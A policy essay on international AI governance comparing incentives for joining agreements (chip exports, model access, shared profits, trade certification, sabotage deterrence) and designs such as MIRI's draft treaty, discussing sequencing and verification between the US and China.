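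If China is that far behind, the weak demand needs explaining. Chinese buyers had seen American policy reverse before. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, and in July it said it would allow them again. A developer that builds its data centres around American chips could lose its supply halfway through a project. Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers. And some Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries instead of importing them, until the Commerce Department restricted this in November.

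America's allies also had reason to feel uneasy. The Netherlands and Japan had limited their exports of chipmaking machines to China at Washington's request, and then Washington let China buy better chips. A government that gives up sales to support a common policy will want assurance that the leading member can't drop the policy for a fee.

If Washington sent 100,000 chips in return for a cap on training, it couldn't take them back from a buyer that later broke the cap. Washington could instead send 10,000 at a time and inspect before each shipment. This works only until the last shipment, so shipments would have to continue for as long as the cap did. Data centres replace their chips every few years, so that is possible unless the buyer learns to make equally good ones.

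### Access to models, and the order of June 2026

Access to the best models is most valuable to countries that can't build their own, and in June 2026 those countries found out how quickly they could lose it.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told Bessent. The order came within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether any outsider had confirmed the flaw.

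Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown lasted 18 days. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily that month.

The licence requirement applied to Britain as much as to China. Allied governments learned that being an ally did not protect their access and that they had no procedure for appeal. This matters for any framework that offers model access as a reward, because outsiders may doubt that the access will last. In the ten-state example, an outsider needs a reward of at least 2.5 to join, so a reward of 3 is enough. If the outsider thinks there is a 20% chance of losing the reward, the reward is worth only 2.4, and the outsider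 stays out. A state that has already moved its hospitals onto the model would also lose more from a cut-off than one that had never adopted it.

Rasser proposes a US agency, set up by law, that would review the security of frontier models and apply proportionate remedies. He also wants a path towards mutual recognition among allies, so that one country could accept another's evaluation. This would make access more dependable, though a president could still override it in an emergency. Letting each member keep a copy of the weights in its own data centre would be a stronger guarantee, but the supplier could not then cut off a member that broke the agreement, and the weights could be stolen from more places. Requiring notice before cutting off access, such as 90 days except in emergencies, would at least give users such as hospitals time to change systems.

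China needs access less because it has capable models of its own, though it still benefits from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers learn from published research and proven methods, and they train their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation. Washington would be reluctant to offer China more access as a reward because it might help China catch up.

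### Shared profits and joint development

Under a windfall clause, a company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, such sharing can make the teams more careful. The promise costs the company little today, and a clause that covered only profits above $500 billion a year would not yet have cost any company anything. But a company that earned that much from AI might be more powerful than most of the governments trying to enforce the clause.

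Safety research is easier to share because the giver keeps it. MacCarthy suggests in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* that China might copy an American safety regime or rely on it. Developers would gladly accept a free method for containing AI agents during tests, but few would accept a limit on training in exchange for one.

Countries without a frontier developer could also build one together. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills and resources. They argue that these countries will otherwise be dependent if they adopt American or Chinese models and weak if they don't. Seven months before the June order, they listed a full cut-off of access among the dangers of dependency.

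The economic case is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. The blueprint projects that by 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Ten countries could split the cost of the cluster, paying about $2 billion each. They would get guaranteed access to the models and a share in running the project.

The partnership's members would start far behind. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 H100s, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 between them. The EU's plan to build five large centres with over 100,000 chips each by 2027 would help. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number includes researchers who left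 for California long ago, and the partnership would have to persuade them to return.

Another frontier project could also make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with full enmity and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three. The blueprint responds that the partnership would specialise in reliable AI and that its models would strengthen members' position in later negotiations. Members could use that position to promote restraint by promising to halt at a given point if the United States and China did the same.

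### Trade limits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and co-authors, proposes using trade to enforce common standards. A new international organisation would certify national jurisdictions rather than companies, by checking whether each state's laws and oversight met minimum standards for AI. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states.

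The threat would work partly through a hold-out's own exporters. A carmaker that feared losing its foreign customers would press its government to adopt the standards, much as American chemical companies pressed the Senate. But a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car whether its designers used an uncertified model. Members of the Montreal Protocol faced this problem with goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 they decided that a ban on such goods was not feasible. An uncertified chatbot or cloud service would be easier to exclude, because the importing state can see who provides it.

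Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr would pressure developers directly. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to require pre-release tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This resembles the EU's approach, but a company would find it harder to abandon a larger group of buyers.

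The United States could put similar pressure on China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow down if that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring it to a mutual deal. In the two-rival game without accident losses, racing is always worth 2 more to China than restraint. A trade penalty of more than 2 for racing would reverse that, but only if the United States lifted the penalty once China held back. If China expects the penalty to stay whatever it does, the penalty lowers the value of both choices equally and gives China no reason to agree.

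In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. To use the lead as leverage, Washington would have to say what China could do to get the controls relaxed.

**Rewards for joining, and what each side risks**

| Reward | Who values it most | Risk to the giver | Risk to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
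| Advanced chips | States that can't make them | A cheat keeps the chips | The supply may stop |
| Restricted models | States with no frontier developer | Rivals learn from the answers | A sudden cut-off |
| Shared profits | Those who expect to lose the race | A very large payment later | The winner may not pay |
| A seat in joint development | Mid-sized economies | Partners may leave with the knowledge | High costs and a late start |
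| Relief from export controls | China | A smaller lead | The controls may return |
| Access to markets | Exporters and AI developers | Retaliation if it shuts others out | Other states set the standards |

### Threats of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems about to gain a decisive lead, its rivals sabotage its AI project, by cyberattack if possible and in the extreme case by striking its data centres. Since every state expects this, none tries for such a lead. The threat doesn't depend on an agreement, so it also applies to states that reject treaties.

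This works only if sabotage is likely to succeed. In the earlier example, a decisive lead made racing alone worth 20, compared with 6 for mutual restraint. If we ignore the risk of accidents and assume that successful sabotage wipes out the gain, sabotage would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to make racing the worse choice. A developer could make sabotage less likely to succeed by spreading its training across many sites or keeping copies of the weights elsewhere.

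The saboteur also has to know when to act. From outside, a training run that produces a slightly better chatbot may look much like one that produces a decisive weapon. If a government watched 20 large runs a year and had a 1% chance of misjudging each, it would have an 18% chance each year of attacking at least one harmless project. A single such mistake between nuclear powers could start a war.

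Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they believed American AI threatened their survival, even if AI could never deliver that much power. The United States could lower this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. China might value such reassurance more than a shipment of chips. A speech would not be enough, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same speech.

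### The complete designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted the most detailed agreement of the four considered here. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Training DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 took about three times the upper limit, so no company could train another model on that scale. People could still use existing models.

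The draft also requires every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to operate in a monitored facility. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold but five years to reach the upper one. A developer could therefore break the approval rule on a small unmonitored cluster, but breaking the ban that way would take too long to be useful.

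The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. The council would appoint the head of a technical body, approve short-notice inspections and pay the regular budget, so other members wouldn't have to pay for the inspectors. It would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the training limits without the council, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

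Other states could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stay out are not allowed to own AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If these measures fail, members may disrupt a dangerous project. This resembles a threat of sabotage, but the draft adds a process for settling disputes first, which should reduce the chance that members attack the wrong project.

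Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would object to its joining as a state. The draft suggests following nuclear practice, where Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement that includes the United States.

Trager and colleagues' design has a much lower entry requirement. Any state could seek certification by bringing its own laws up to the standard, which could become stricter as governments agreed on the risks. The design needs no fixed cap on training. It would also let each state regulate its own companies, which should appeal to governments that dislike foreign regulators. But a state could pass good laws and then not enforce them, so the certifiers would have to examine how its regulators act in practice.

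**Three designs compared**

| | MIRI draft (2025) | Certification (2023) | Oxford blueprint (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | United States and China | States willing to apply common standards | Mid-sized economies |
| Limits | Caps on training, bans on some research | Minimum standards in national law | None on the leading powers |
| Reward for members | Security, AI infrastructure | Trade with other certified states | Guaranteed access to shared models |
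| Way in | Accepting the limits and inspections | Passing a review of laws and oversight | Contributing money, chips, data or talent |
| Cost of being outside | No large-scale AI chips, possible sanctions | Lost markets, possibly lost chips | Continued dependence on others' models |

A state that left one of these arrangements would face the same consequences as one that never joined, but it could take knowledge or equipment with it. A member that left the joint project would know how to build the model and might host some of its computers. A state that left MIRI's coalition would have data centres on its own soil. MIRI's researchers concede that such a state might build a superintelligence before others could stop it, and that dismantling the chips would give others more time. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue using current AI. A certified state that left would have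 the least to take, because certification gives it access to markets rather than equipment.

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue from the interests of the two leading powers that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each. A day later, they published a governance proposal in Just Security, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026).

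In the two-rival game, this is true only if both states fear a large enough accident and each expects the other to hold back. An agreement can let each state see what the other is doing, but the estimate of the danger has to come from evidence that both governments accept. A model that assumes two rational powers is therefore most useful once their leaders fear much the same danger.

### Which parties should go first

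MIRI's researchers start with the United States and China because no smaller combination would achieve much. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Werbach (2025) likewise argues in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that neither power can deal with the risks alone, and that the hardest problems of oversight require both to be directly involved.

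But these are also the two governments that have most firmly refused to slow down. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing would see any limit on its AI as arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists describe as a "struggle" great powers use to protect their advantages. Some of these strategists believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If everyone else has to wait for these two governments, nothing may happen for years.

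Governments can change their minds quickly after a shock. According to the same article, American and Soviet nuclear talks had no substantive results until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. That is slightly too strong, since the two countries had agreed in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to ban nuclear explosions in Antarctica. But they signed a partial test ban within ten months of the crisis. They could move that fast because their scientists and diplomats had worked on the subject since 1958. The crisis made both governments willing to agree, but the treaty left out underground tests because the two sides had never settled how to inspect for them.

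ChinaTalk raises a different objection, that the United States could slow down without waiting for China. If American companies held back each model for six extra months, Chinese developers would have nothing new to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. This weakens the claim that only a joint slowdown is safe for Washington, but an agreement would still be needed. Chinese developers would eventually reach the same dangerous capabilities, and slower American progress would not oblige them to take precautions.

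A coalition of willing countries could start sooner. By late October 2026, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for an international AI agency, and LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda to the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. But these countries train few of the models they want to control. As buyers, they can only make a company accept measures that cost it less than losing their business. If they accounted for $10 billion of a developer's revenue, they could probably impose a $1 billion testing programme, but not a training cap that cost the developer $15 billion.

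Supporters can reply that tests are a useful result in themselves, and that the coalition might include ASML's home country and other suppliers whose goods developers can't easily replace. But the June order showed that Washington can forbid an American company to serve foreign customers, so a dispute over safety rules could end with the coalition losing the models it had hoped to regulate. Joint development would give members a fallback, but it would be expensive.

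Singapore would rather include all countries from the start. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He suggested the telecommunications agency ITU as a model for technical standards and the IAEA as a model for verification. Biometric Update reports that by 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations. The legislators argue that countries that use AI in public services should have a say even if they don't build it.

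Talks among all states are slow, and any early text would probably contain little. That may be acceptable for a framework convention, which sets out aims and procedures and leaves firm limits to later protocols. Governments signed such a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on limits in Montreal two years later. They signed one on climate change in 1992 and agreed on a protocol with targets in 1997, but the protocol didn't take effect until 2005. Singapore's proposal could follow either path. Balakrishnan would start with comparable tests and cross-border incident reports, which states could begin using before anyone ratified a treaty.

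### Narrow duties first, or limits at once

Most people who favour small steps hope to build up to larger ones. The modest information exchange that MacCarthy proposes between Washington and Beijing would be one such step. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests extending the two countries' understanding about human control of nuclear weapons to AI-accelerated threats to biosecurity. Each step would give officials some practice working together without requiring a company to give up a product.

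The main argument against this order is that AI will keep advancing in the meantime. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises governments against taking smaller steps first because the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand" and may not become much clearer before it is too late. In Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence*, Andrea Miotti argues that pre-release tests and export controls fall far short of what is needed while companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

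Delay also makes a limit on computation harder to enforce. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and MIRI's draft would not require approval for it. The draft therefore also bans research into better methods. The American and Chinese governments took two and a half years to get from their first meeting in Geneva to a principle about military decisions, and in that time the required computation would fall about sixteenfold.

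A working paper of October 2026, by more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada, proposes that factories stop making chips that can train new frontier models, a limit that would not depend on counting operations. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but lack operations needed for training. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus by two of the researchers, describes a pause of about ten years. Companies could keep selling their current services, so they would lose less than under a general ban on AI chips. Governments would still have to deal with the millions of training chips already in data centres, which MIRI's researchers warn could be enough to train dangerous systems.

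The objection to all these plans is that governments won't accept them now. MIRI's researchers admit that the political will doesn't exist, and their paper sets out a staged route that begins with confidence-building and transparency. The annotated draft advises a different order, which MIRI thinks is the safest. The staged route gives governments something to do if they refuse that order.

Whether early steps are worth taking depends on which later measures they prepare for. Tested inspection equipment does a great deal to make a training cap possible, while a hotline does little. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes Chinese and Western researchers, examines how to turn safety goals into claims that each side can check. This work is partly preparation for more capable systems, which may need more ambitious measures. Fist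 and colleagues also want governments to develop verification before deciding whether to slow AI research.

Governments could also agree now on when limits would begin. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. For example, both countries could promise to halt larger training runs once any model passed an agreed test of hacking ability. This promise would be easier to obtain than an immediate cap because neither country would give up anything when it signed.

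It is hard to decide where to set the trigger. MIRI's researchers argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a warning sign may come too late. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it succeeds at half of a set of attacks, and each new generation doubles the success rate. A trigger at 40% would leave no room for another generation, while one at 10% would leave room for two. The lower trigger is safer, but today's leading models may already have passed it, in which case the two governments would be negotiating an immediate limit after all.
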